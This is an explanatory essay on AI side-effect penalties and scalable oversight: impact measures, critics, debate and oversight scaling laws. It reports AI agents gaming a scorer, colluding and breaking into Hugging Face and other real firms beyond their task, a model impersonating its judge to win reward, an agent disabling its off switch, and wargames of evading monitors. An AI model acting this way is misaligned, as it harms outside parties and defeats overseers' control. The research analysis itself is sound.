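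| Stepwise inaction | The world if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The robot ignores delayed effects |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish is moving towards a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so a robot that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Turner calls this behaviour *clinginess*. A critic of whitelisting considered this the method's most serious fault, because adding a safeguard to an already safe system should at least do no harm.

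The inaction baseline solves the sushi problem, since the customer would have eaten the dish even if the robot had done nothing. But it can also give a robot a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns 50 for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a change. If the penalty is 2 on each of the 15 remaining steps, the robot ends up with 20. If it rescues the vase and immediately puts it back on the belt, it keeps nearly all of the 50. Similarly, a system might cure people of cancer and then kill the same number to keep its overall impact low.

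The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes the robot for each change only once, when the robot makes it. But a commenter on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* pointed out that a robot could put a vase on a conveyor belt and receive no penalty when the vase broke a few steps later, because by then it would have broken whether or not the robot took its latest action. Designers can deal with this by simulating what would happen later with and without each action, but the robot then needs a good model of the world.

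"Doing nothing" can also be a bad baseline. If a robot is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means crashing the car. Krakovna and colleagues note that the robot would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Designers could use "keep following the road" as the baseline, but then they would have to choose a suitable default for each task.

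Undoing an effect is sometimes right. In 2020, Krakovna and other researchers proposed a related method, which rewards a system for staying able to carry out tasks it might receive later. According to Rohin Shah's newsletter summary, they wanted to keep the incentive to undo things. For example, someone who opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out. They would prevent the vase problem by rewarding the robot for the vase being off the belt rather than for taking it off. But designers can do this only if they already know which results should last.

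Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines on small grids, with a simple learning agent that practised each task 10,000 times. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour. In two tests, adding a penalty for side effects caused the undesired behaviour. In the sushi test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents using relative reachability or AUP with the starting-state baseline scored 0. In the conveyor-belt vase test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while an agent using the standard version of relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0.

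A third test showed why designers might still want a penalty. An agent had to push a box out of its way without jamming it in a corner. It scored 0 with no penalty and close to 1 with a relative reachability or AUP penalty. Both measures did well in all three tests when they used the stepwise baseline.

The researchers tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that scored best. The score reflected the designers' true preferences, which the agent never saw. The tests therefore show that a suitable strength exists for these tasks, but not that designers could find it without already knowing which outcomes they wanted.

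### From small grids to language models

The experiments before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest because they used simple agents in artificial worlds. In 2018 Turner tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most 5 by 5 squares. He rewarded the agents for reaching a goal square quickly and did not explicitly penalise them for breaking things. An ordinary agent finished every level but broke more than 80 vases. The whitelisting agent finished every level without breaking anything, as long as it could recognise objects fairly reliably. When Turner made recognition harder, the whitelisting agent failed up to 10 levels.

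The first AUP tests used five small grids that Turner and colleagues chose to expose particular faults. In one, the agent could jam a crate in a corner, and in another it could bump into a person walking back and forth. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 if it caused the side effect, but it could not observe this penalty. In the standard set-up, it had 30 random extra goals and trained for 6,000 episodes.

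In the crate test, five random goals were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect. If one of the goals had to resemble "don't cause side effects", designers would expect to need an enormous number of random goals. That five were enough is good evidence that abilities to achieve different goals are linked, at least in such simple worlds.

The tests also revealed two problems. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task by reaching the goal square. Finishing ended the episode and made all the extra goals unattainable, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which is negative. The simplest version of AUP also failed to stop the agent from disabling its off switch. The penalty for disabling it immediately was only 1, because an agent that waited one step could still disable it then. Comparing disabling the switch with being shut down would have given a penalty of 250.

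Later experiments used SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours and a small disturbance can spread a long way. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the tasks, described side effects as a large, unsolved problem and predicted that impact measures would need more research before they worked in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli made some progress in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks and found that one random extra goal was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects, with little loss of efficiency.

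A more recent experiment applied a similar penalty to language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. At each point the model rated about five available actions for usefulness. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated them, each for a different concern: harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. The penalty was the total difference between an action's ratings and those of a cautious baseline action. The system then chose the action with the highest value of

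usefulness − λ × penalty

The designers don't have to guess λ, because the system adjusts it after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures avoidable ethical violations, α (alpha) is the violation rate the designers will tolerate, and η (eta) controls the size of the adjustment. In these games η was 0.1, so with a 15% target (α = 0.15), a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.085 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.015. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over 10 runs of 100 steps each.

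| Setting | Violation rate | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

The 15% target reduced violations by about 41% with no clear loss of reward. Overman and Bayati describe this reduction as halving violations. Stricter targets reduced the reward. In a separate coding test, weaker models also kept a deliberately sabotaging agent close to the target rate, though the system solved fewer problems than without oversight.

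This is encouraging, but the method uses a lot of information about human values. The overseers had instructions about ethics, and the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. A random set of goals might have done much worse.

The method also learns from its failures, so it is poorly suited to preventing a harm that can happen only once. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after n actions is at most

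α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ, and λ̄ is a value high enough to make the system always choose the baseline action. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the second term adds 11 percentage points after 100 actions and 0.11 points after 10,000. That may be acceptable for lies in a game, but the guarantee would allow an extinction in the first 100 actions. Overman and Bayati themselves say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

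Overman and Bayati apply their penalty when the system acts, so it affects every choice, whatever the model learned in training. This is an advantage over putting the penalty in the training reward, because a system may not learn the aim its reward was meant to teach, as with the robot that avoided tables instead of vases.

### Learning what matters or understanding it first

The use of overseers in that experiment is close to Christiano's proposal on Arbital that a system should predict which changes people would call problematic. The system could learn whatever idea of impact helped it make those predictions, but Yudkowsky wanted researchers to understand "low impact" before relying on it.

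Christiano gave three reasons for his approach. Learning from data has a much better record than working out rules by hand. A learned measure is easy to add to existing AI systems, whereas a handwritten one would seem to need big changes to them. He also doubted that "low impact" has a clean definition, and the baseline problems support that doubt, since each simple definition avoided one bad result but allowed another.

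Yudkowsky wanted an explicit measure for two reasons. First, developers might not want to make a system intelligent enough to learn everything they needed it to, and an explicit measure could make its learning easier. Second, a learned measure might fail in some unusual case, just as certain patterns of static can fool an image classifier. The danger would grow whenever the system gained new options, because its planner would be searching for plans that the measure scored as safe. If researchers understood the measure, they could be more confident that it would keep working as the system became more capable.

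Christiano recognised this danger. He worried most about the shift from a weak system with simple plans to a smarter one with cleverer plans, some of which it might have optimised to look low-impact. He also agreed that researchers should think about which measure a system would learn, and wondered whether he and Yudkowsky were only emphasising different parts of the same work. He thought a system that predicted badly would expect that people might object to very many changes, and could respond by being cautious. Yudkowsky again answered that human attention would run out.

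Yudkowsky traced the disagreement to how much programmers need to understand. He said he would be much less worried if a simple, trainable concept could cover everything an AI shouldn't do, still let it do something important, and remain reliable under strong optimisation. Christiano doesn't need a concept that good, provided the system can detect when it is uncertain. Both positions therefore depend on how reliable learned judgments remain when a capable planner searches for their weaknesses. The MACHIAVELLI games don't test this, because the model chose from a short list of actions and couldn't invent one that would fool the overseers.

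### Tasks that have large effects

Wei Dai questioned whether either kind of impact measure would be useful for the tasks people most want AI to do, such as "make money" and "win this war", which require large changes to the world. To make money acceptably, a system may exploit quirks in the stock market but may not hack a bank. To win a war acceptably, it has to spare civilians and treat prisoners humanely, without valuing civilian lives so highly that human shields become an unbeatable tactic. Dai argued that a system with the detailed understanding of human values these tasks require could also use it on simpler tasks, so it wouldn't need a separate way to avoid side effects.

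Turner replied that designers may not know whether a system has that understanding. They might want an impact measure, like an off switch, as protection in case they have made a mistake. Dai accepted that this made sense of the idea, but noted that other researchers had presented low impact as a main safety method, a way to get useful work from advanced AI before anyone knows how to give it the right values.

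Another participant suggested sorting effects by their causes. If a robot builds a house for a family, the family's better life follows from having the house, so it is probably intended. If the robot tears down the neighbours' house for materials, that damage doesn't follow from the family having a house, so it is probably unintended. For a task such as making money, the system could list the remaining effects and score them. Dai doubted that anyone could write the scoring rule without describing human values. The rule would have to allow selling useful gadgets but forbid running Ponzi schemes and selling biological weapon designs or gadgets that might catch fire.

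Dai's objection is convincing for large tasks. In the omelette example, a single number could separate breaking the eggs from breaking the vase because the reward for breaking the eggs was much greater. A profitable fraud can have a large reward too, so no penalty on the size of a change will reliably separate it from a profitable invention. The objection is weaker for smaller tasks, such as carrying a box or updating a database, where a system can do its job without changing much else.

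Christiano has raised a related doubt about the slow disasters he expects, in which the world changes faster and faster and people gradually lose the ability to steer it. Nobody in that situation wants AI to have a small impact, because people need its help to cope with the other changes. Limits on individual systems may also fail to limit their combined effect. If 1,000 companies each run a system that is allowed to use up to 0.1% of a country's farmland, together they can use all of it.

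### Limiting the search

Designers can also limit how hard a system searches for the best plan, without measuring its impact. An impact penalty can encourage excessive optimisation. For example, a system told to paint one car pink with as little impact as possible might search through strange plans to reduce its impact in the twentieth decimal place.

A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks plans by how well they do the task and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best one. Its designers give it a source of fairly safe plans, such as those a competent person might come up with. If a fraction p of all these plans is disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous one is at most p/q, even if every disastrous plan ranks near the top.

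Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the ways a person might carry the box would break the vase. A quantiliser that chooses from the top 10% breaks the vase at most 1% of the time, whereas a system that always takes the quickest route breaks it every time if that route goes through the vase. A smaller q makes the robot better at its task but weakens the guarantee. At the top 1%, the chance of breaking the vase could be as high as 10%.

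The designers need a source of plans that seldom produces disastrous ones, but they don't need to know which plans those are. Even with such a source, the risk builds up over many uses. If one plan in a million is catastrophic and the system chooses from the top 1%, each choice carries a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 independent choices could carry a total risk of almost 10%. The method is also unlikely to find plans that its source almost never produces, so a quantiliser based on what people would do is unlikely to find a cure that no person would think of.

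## Whether reviewers helped by AI can find the dangerous action

A system has to search widely to find a cure that no person would think of, and people then have to check what it proposes. In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, the system ranks a catastrophic act 1,000th for suspicion, and ten checkers never reach it because they can make only 440 checks a day, just 40 of them detailed. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was counting on having only a few easy, obvious things to check. Yudkowsky feared that any procedure strict enough to catch disasters would also flag a huge number of harmless actions, because the AI would not know enough to distinguish harmless actions from disastrous ones.

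### What AI help would have to change

AI could speed up the checks or rank the actions better. To give the 1,000th action a quick check, the team needs either about 2.3 times as many quick checks or a ranking that moves the action up to 440th. To give it a detailed check, the team needs either 25 times as many detailed checks or a ranking that puts the action in the top 40. The two improvements multiply, so five times as many detailed checks would be enough if a better ranking also moved the action up to 200th.

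Ranking becomes very difficult when dangerous actions are rare. In an invented example, a system proposes 100,000 actions a day, one of which is dangerous. An AI screener flags 99% of dangerous actions along with some harmless ones, and the ten checkers choose at random among the flagged actions. The table shows how likely they are to check the dangerous one.

| Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a day | Chance of any check | Chance of a detailed check |
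|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 44% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 99% | 99% |

Even if a screener correctly classifies 99% of harmless actions and 99% of dangerous ones, only about 1 in 1,000 of the actions it flags is dangerous. For detailed checks, cutting its false alarms to a tenth would help as much as hiring 90 more checkers. If a dangerous action occurred only once in 100 days, the team would see about 100,000 false alarms for each real one, and would probably stop taking alarms seriously.

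### Adding a critic

In the simplest form of AI-assisted review, one model proposes an answer, a second model says whether it agrees and why, and a reviewer reads both before deciding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with AI models in every role. A weaker model judged whether a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles were correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the stronger model argued for its own answer and no second model replied.

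The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the judge's score rose or fell when a critic took part. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

| Task | Stronger model (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
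| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes could easily be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the answer itself 67–82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%, and it summarised the critique instead of testing it.

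Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that a critic helps when it is better than the judge and the judge tests its claims, though they had only five pairings. People often defend oversight on the grounds that checking an answer is easier than finding one. That wasn't enough in this experiment, where every stronger model was better at checking than at solving, including in the two pairings where the critic didn't help.

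Where the critic helped, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected roughly as many correct ones as before, as the checking budget requires. But between a quarter and two-fifths of the stronger models' solutions were wrong, whereas dangerous actions may be one in 100,000. A rise of half a percentage point in the false alarm rate would be hard to detect in an experiment of this size, but it would send the ten checkers 500 more alarms a day. Earlier studies also found that AI critics sometimes invent problems.

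The method takes little work, because one critique gave nearly all the benefit. Judges who also read rebuttals reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. But the judges' accuracy was within 3 points of the critic's, so judges will usually miss a danger that the critic overlooks.

### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. The proposal relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares the judge to an eight-year-old who has inherited a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't assess the candidates directly, but could let them criticise one another and then check only basic facts.

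In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people, using scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The participants first chose between two statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three rounds, each defending one statement in about 100 words per turn, and the participants chose again. In the consultancy condition, a single copy defended one statement, which might be the false one, and answered the participant's questions.

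| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The judges who saw a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had deliberately balanced the groups so that about half the participants held a false belief about the topic. A gain of 16 points is substantial for about 600 words of reading, but a single judge was still wrong 42% of the time. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but this left only 28% of the judgments. Reviewers could pass the doubtful cases on for a detailed check, though a quarter of the confident judgments would still be wrong.

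The earlier experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had a similar result with claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people who started with mainstream beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%. Both experiments suggest that reviewers should not rely on a single system's account of its own plan. In both, though, someone already knew the right answer and could assign a debater to defend it. When a system proposes a new plan, a debater has to find the danger before it can argue that the plan is dangerous.

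People can't judge enough debates to cover 100,000 actions a day, so AI models would have to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges much less reliably than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, made no clear difference to several other models, and reduced the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. But the larger models were far more accurate before any debate than the people were afterwards. This comparison favors the models, since the researchers had not selected any of them for false beliefs in that test, but it suggests that an AI judge may be a better reviewer than a person even when debate doesn't improve its accuracy.

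### Dividing the question

Reviewers can also break a hard judgment into smaller ones. Few people could tell whether a large software update for an energy grid is safe. With AI help, reviewers might be able to tell which settings the update changes, what those settings used to prevent, and whether the safety tests still measure the same thing. Answering any of these questions would have revealed the problem in the example of the grid agent that loosened the safety thresholds and altered the simulator.

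This works when one of the parts is dangerous, but less well when the parts are dangerous only in combination. Suppose one update reduces the grid's spare capacity from 10% to 5%, and another postpones spring maintenance, which takes 7% of capacity out of use, until the hottest week of summer. A reviewer who sees only the first may reasonably conclude that 5% is enough, and a reviewer who sees only the second may assume there is still 10% to spare. Someone has to check how the parts interact, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly. Twenty parts have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

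There is much less evidence about this method than about critics and debate. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can turn a vague judgment into specific claims that a judge can check, but they didn't test this on open-ended tasks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report the nearest result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They had a model set out its mathematical solutions in short numbered steps, which might have made errors easier for an AI judge to find. Accuracy peaked lower than in training without this format, then fell rapidly. They suspect that the model put effort into the format at the expense of the mathematics. Their test changed how the model presented an answer, but the same judge still assessed the whole answer, so it provides little evidence about dividing the work among reviewers.

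### When the reviewed system is much stronger

All these methods might work today but fail once the systems under review are far more capable than the reviewers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the success of oversight changes as this gap grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which one model tried to evade oversight and another tried to stop it.

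They measured strength with *Elo ratings*, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if it is 200 points behind and 9% if it is 400 points behind. These ratings measure skill in a particular game. As a model's general ability increases, which the researchers took from public chatbot rankings, its skill at overseeing may improve faster or slower than its skill at evading oversight.

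They also examined plans in which, as with the 12-month and 24-month agents, each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger successor. Every step has to succeed, so the plan's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger in general ability, each point adds equally to both skills, and neither side has an advantage when their abilities are equal. Overseeing it in one step succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each step succeeds 36% of the time, but all four succeed less than 2% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, the whole plan succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. Small steps help only when the task favours the overseer, and too many of them reduce the benefit.

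Engels and colleagues fitted lines to each game's results and used them to estimate the success rate at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer had to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify and vote out a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after a debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
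| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is unimpressive, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The success rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

These figures are bleak, but they come from tests against opponents that were trying to win. A system with core alignment would point out a fault in its own program if it knew about it. One result from the programming game is encouraging for such a system. Stronger models were better at producing hidden faults that worked, but the overseers caught those faults about as often as they caught faults from weaker models. However, the programs were much simpler than real software, and the researchers tested models that are now well behind the best.

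The critic experiment also suggests a way to oversee a system more capable than the judge, since the critic can be as capable as the system. Earlier work that Elasky and colleagues cite found that larger models are better critics, though their answers are also harder to criticise. If both trends continue, the critic may keep up with the system even as the human judge falls behind. The judge would then have to test the critic's claims, which the weaker judges in two of the five pairings mostly failed to do.

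### Reviewing a sample of decisions

Christiano proposes that people carefully evaluate a random sample of a system's decisions, with help from AI assistants, and train the system on the results. If reviewers would predictably give a low score to any action the system knows people would dislike on reflection, training should favour a system that tries to choose good actions. That system would also choose well in the cases nobody reviewed.

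Random sampling makes much better use of a small number of checks, but mainly for catching repeated errors. Suppose reviewers check 440 of 100,000 actions, or 0.44%. If the system makes the same mistake 1,000 times a day, the sample will include it about four times a day, and developers can correct the behavior. A mistake that the system makes once has a 0.44% chance of appearing in the sample.

One critic asked Christiano to imagine reviewers who can evaluate plans up to a day ahead. The planning system then learns to plan years ahead and proposes something whose harm appears much later, and the reviewers approve it. Christiano replied that the critic hadn't explained how the planner gained this ability or why the reviewing system couldn't gain it the same way. In his version, one model does both the planning and the reviewing and learns from the same data, so if it can plan years ahead,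 it should also be able to describe what the plan would do.

That is a good reply if the model uses everything it knows when it answers reviewers' questions. Christiano regards getting a model to do this as an open problem, and his own research concerned cases where a planner implicitly understands the consequences of a plan but the reviewing system doesn't use that knowledge. He has also said he worries mainly about systems that deliberately try to disempower humanity, not about whether a system correctly estimates the dangers of an extreme plan. His proposal is therefore better suited to producing core alignment than to catching an honest mistake that neither the planner nor the reviewer recognises.

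John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objects that reviewers reward what looks good to them, which may differ from what is good. This can be a problem even if the system isn't trying to fool anyone. Suppose it drafts 1,000 maintenance plans for the grid, and reviewers choose the one that seems best. Fifty omit a slow test that the reviewers don't know is necessary. Those plans look faster than the rest and otherwise identical to them, so the reviewers choose one of the fifty. This is Goodhart's law again, with the reviewers' approval as the measure.

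Kenton, Rohin Shah and colleagues saw something like this happen when they trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker Gemini model judged its answer correct. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The trained model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every answer. The judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

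The researchers then also trained the model as a critic, rewarding it more when the judge rejected the answer. This kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program checked answers against the correct ones. It also didn't collapse afterwards, which matters more than the two-point gain. On tasks where nobody knows the correct answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

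The experiment also supports Wentworth's objection, because the critic learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no length limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and restricting its replies, the critic began inventing quotations and easily swayed the judge. Letting the first model reply offset much of this effect.

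In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whichever side that verdict favoured. The critic learned to do this only slowly, although separate training showed that it could learn to recognise the truth. So an AI assistant may identify the danger and still fail to convince the reviewer.

### Errors that reviewers share

If AI systems stand in for human reviewers by predicting what a person would say, small prediction errors can add up. Yudkowsky (2015) raised this problem in response to Christiano's argument that an AI which works well with human involvement could be made to work with very little, as long as it predicted people's responses well enough. Yudkowsky imagined a remark that a person would make at least once in 100 rounds of instructions, and whose absence would be catastrophic. In any single round, the best prediction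 is that the person won't make it. A system that always follows the best prediction will be right in 99 rounds out of 100 but will never produce the remark.

Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that if the remark hasn't appeared after 99 rounds, a good predictor should expect it in the last one. That would solve the example as stated, but he thought a system with incomplete knowledge might well miss it. There may also be no last round, only a gradual decline over a million rounds. Designers could reduce the problem by having the system sample from the things a person might say, instead of always choosing the likeliest. If the remark has a 1% chance in each round, it would then appear at least once in 100 rounds about 63% of the time, which is not reliable enough for a remark that prevents a catastrophe.

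Yudkowsky's other example involves ten barrels that a person can look inside but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, but it contains white ones. The prediction was reasonable given the evidence, yet it is an obvious mistake to the person. Yudkowsky takes this as the reason to keep people involved, since a new situation may depend on something in human values that earlier answers didn't reveal.

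An AI critic may have the same gap in its knowledge as the system it criticises, especially if developers trained both on similar data. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a judge hears from two more capable advisers and almost always accepts their answer if they agree. This is sensible when the advisers' mistakes are unrelated, but if both overlook the same danger, they won't disagree about it, and the judge gets no warning.

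Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges a true belief about a topic and others a false one, then had them deliberate in panels of three or seven. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, they tended to give in to the majority. With seven judges, those in the minority with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those in the minority with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies and gave them different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Deliberation raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but did not improve the uniform ones.

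Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no clear difference, so a developer would gain more from adding a different model than from adding more copies of the same one. But the researchers had planted the false beliefs separately in each judge. A gap that comes from the training data could affect every company's models, because they all learn from much the same text, and mixing models would then help less. Human reviewers have different experience, but they share some of these gaps, since models learn mostly from what people have written.

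### Review before an action and repair after it

Reviewers who assess an action in advance have to predict what it will do. Once it has happened, they can look at the results and concentrate on the cases that went badly. That is a much easier task, and in a low-stakes setting it is enough. For other actions, it depends on whether there is time, which means that

time to notice + time to decide + time to repair < time until the harm becomes irreversible

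Inspectors can prevent a disaster even if nobody recognised the danger before the agent acted. Suppose the grid agent loosens a safety threshold three weeks before a heatwave that will cause a fatal blackout unless the old setting is restored, which takes a day. If an audit always reveals the change, and the change is equally likely to fall at any point between audits, inspectors who audit the settings every 30 days have a two-in-three chance of finding it in time. With weekly audits, they are certain to.

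Many harms leave time to notice and correct them. An owner can replace a vase, an engineer can restore a deleted database from a backup, and a bank can compensate customers whom a faulty system refused loans. Loss of farmland may take years to become irreversible, though even plenty of time didn't help in the stories of the police force and the production web, where people didn't agree that anything was wrong. A released pathogen or a genetic change spreading through wild insects leaves almost no time, because people can't recall it once they notice it, so all the review has to happen before the release.

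Reviewers could therefore sort actions by whether people can undo them, and check in advance only the irreversible ones. If 300 of the 100,000 daily actions are irreversible, ten checkers can look at all of them, with 140 checks to spare. They would have time to check only 40 of the 300 in detail, so they would still need AI help to review them all properly, but the AI would no longer have to be an almost perfect screener. It is also easier to judge whether an action can be undone than whether it is dangerous, and the answer depends less on human values.

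The sorting can go wrong, and a sorting mistake is worse than a missed alarm because nobody will look at the action until it is too late. The designers of the insect project might have classed it as reversible if they believed a second genetic change could cancel the first. A sequence of reversible actions can also have an irreversible result, as when a company replaces its staff one at a time until nobody remembers how to do the work. Reviewers would therefore have to examine sequences as well as single actions, which adds back some of the work that sorting saved them.

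Checking in advance also takes time that people may not want to spend. The ministers who feared a famine skipped the island trial because it would have delayed the release. AI reviewers could help by working faster, since a minister is more likely to wait a day than a year for a warning. But some dangers only show up in a trial, and faster reviewers can't shorten the time an insect population takes to breed on the island.

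## What recent failures show about cause and detection

Several times in 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations without being asked to, during tests of how well the agents could find weaknesses in software. The developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI, have each published an account of what happened in their own tests. These accounts bear on both parts of the dispute because they describe what the agents were aiming at and how long people took to notice.

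### An attack in pursuit of a test score

From July 11 to 13, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a set of 898 security exercises. In each one, an agent must use a particular weakness in a practice program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records over six days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had a task that was impossible to complete by the permitted method. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the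 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident.

The agents soon worked out the correct flags by cheating. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to reject any flag obtained the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer in fact checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

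The break-in was a side effect in the sense that nobody asked for it and the agents had no interest in harming Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical account of the attack, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents also had the wrong aim. They pursued a passing score, which is only a proxy for what OpenAI wanted to know, namely whether they could do the exercises.

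A system with the right aim would stop once it knew it was doing harm. Many of these agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and then carried on. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. On this evidence, most of the agents lacked core alignment, at least in this setting.

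METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its account of their actions. The records were so long that the researchers relied on AI to read most of them, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable. They also had no access to the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so they couldn't test how it would behave if the task were possible or the scorer's rules were clear.

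### Agents that took real targets for practice ones

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. The earliest cases dated from April. The models' task was to find a flag on another machine in a simulated network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests.

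The six runs make up three incidents, each with a different model, and the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in none of them did it stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
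- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the company was real, it stopped.

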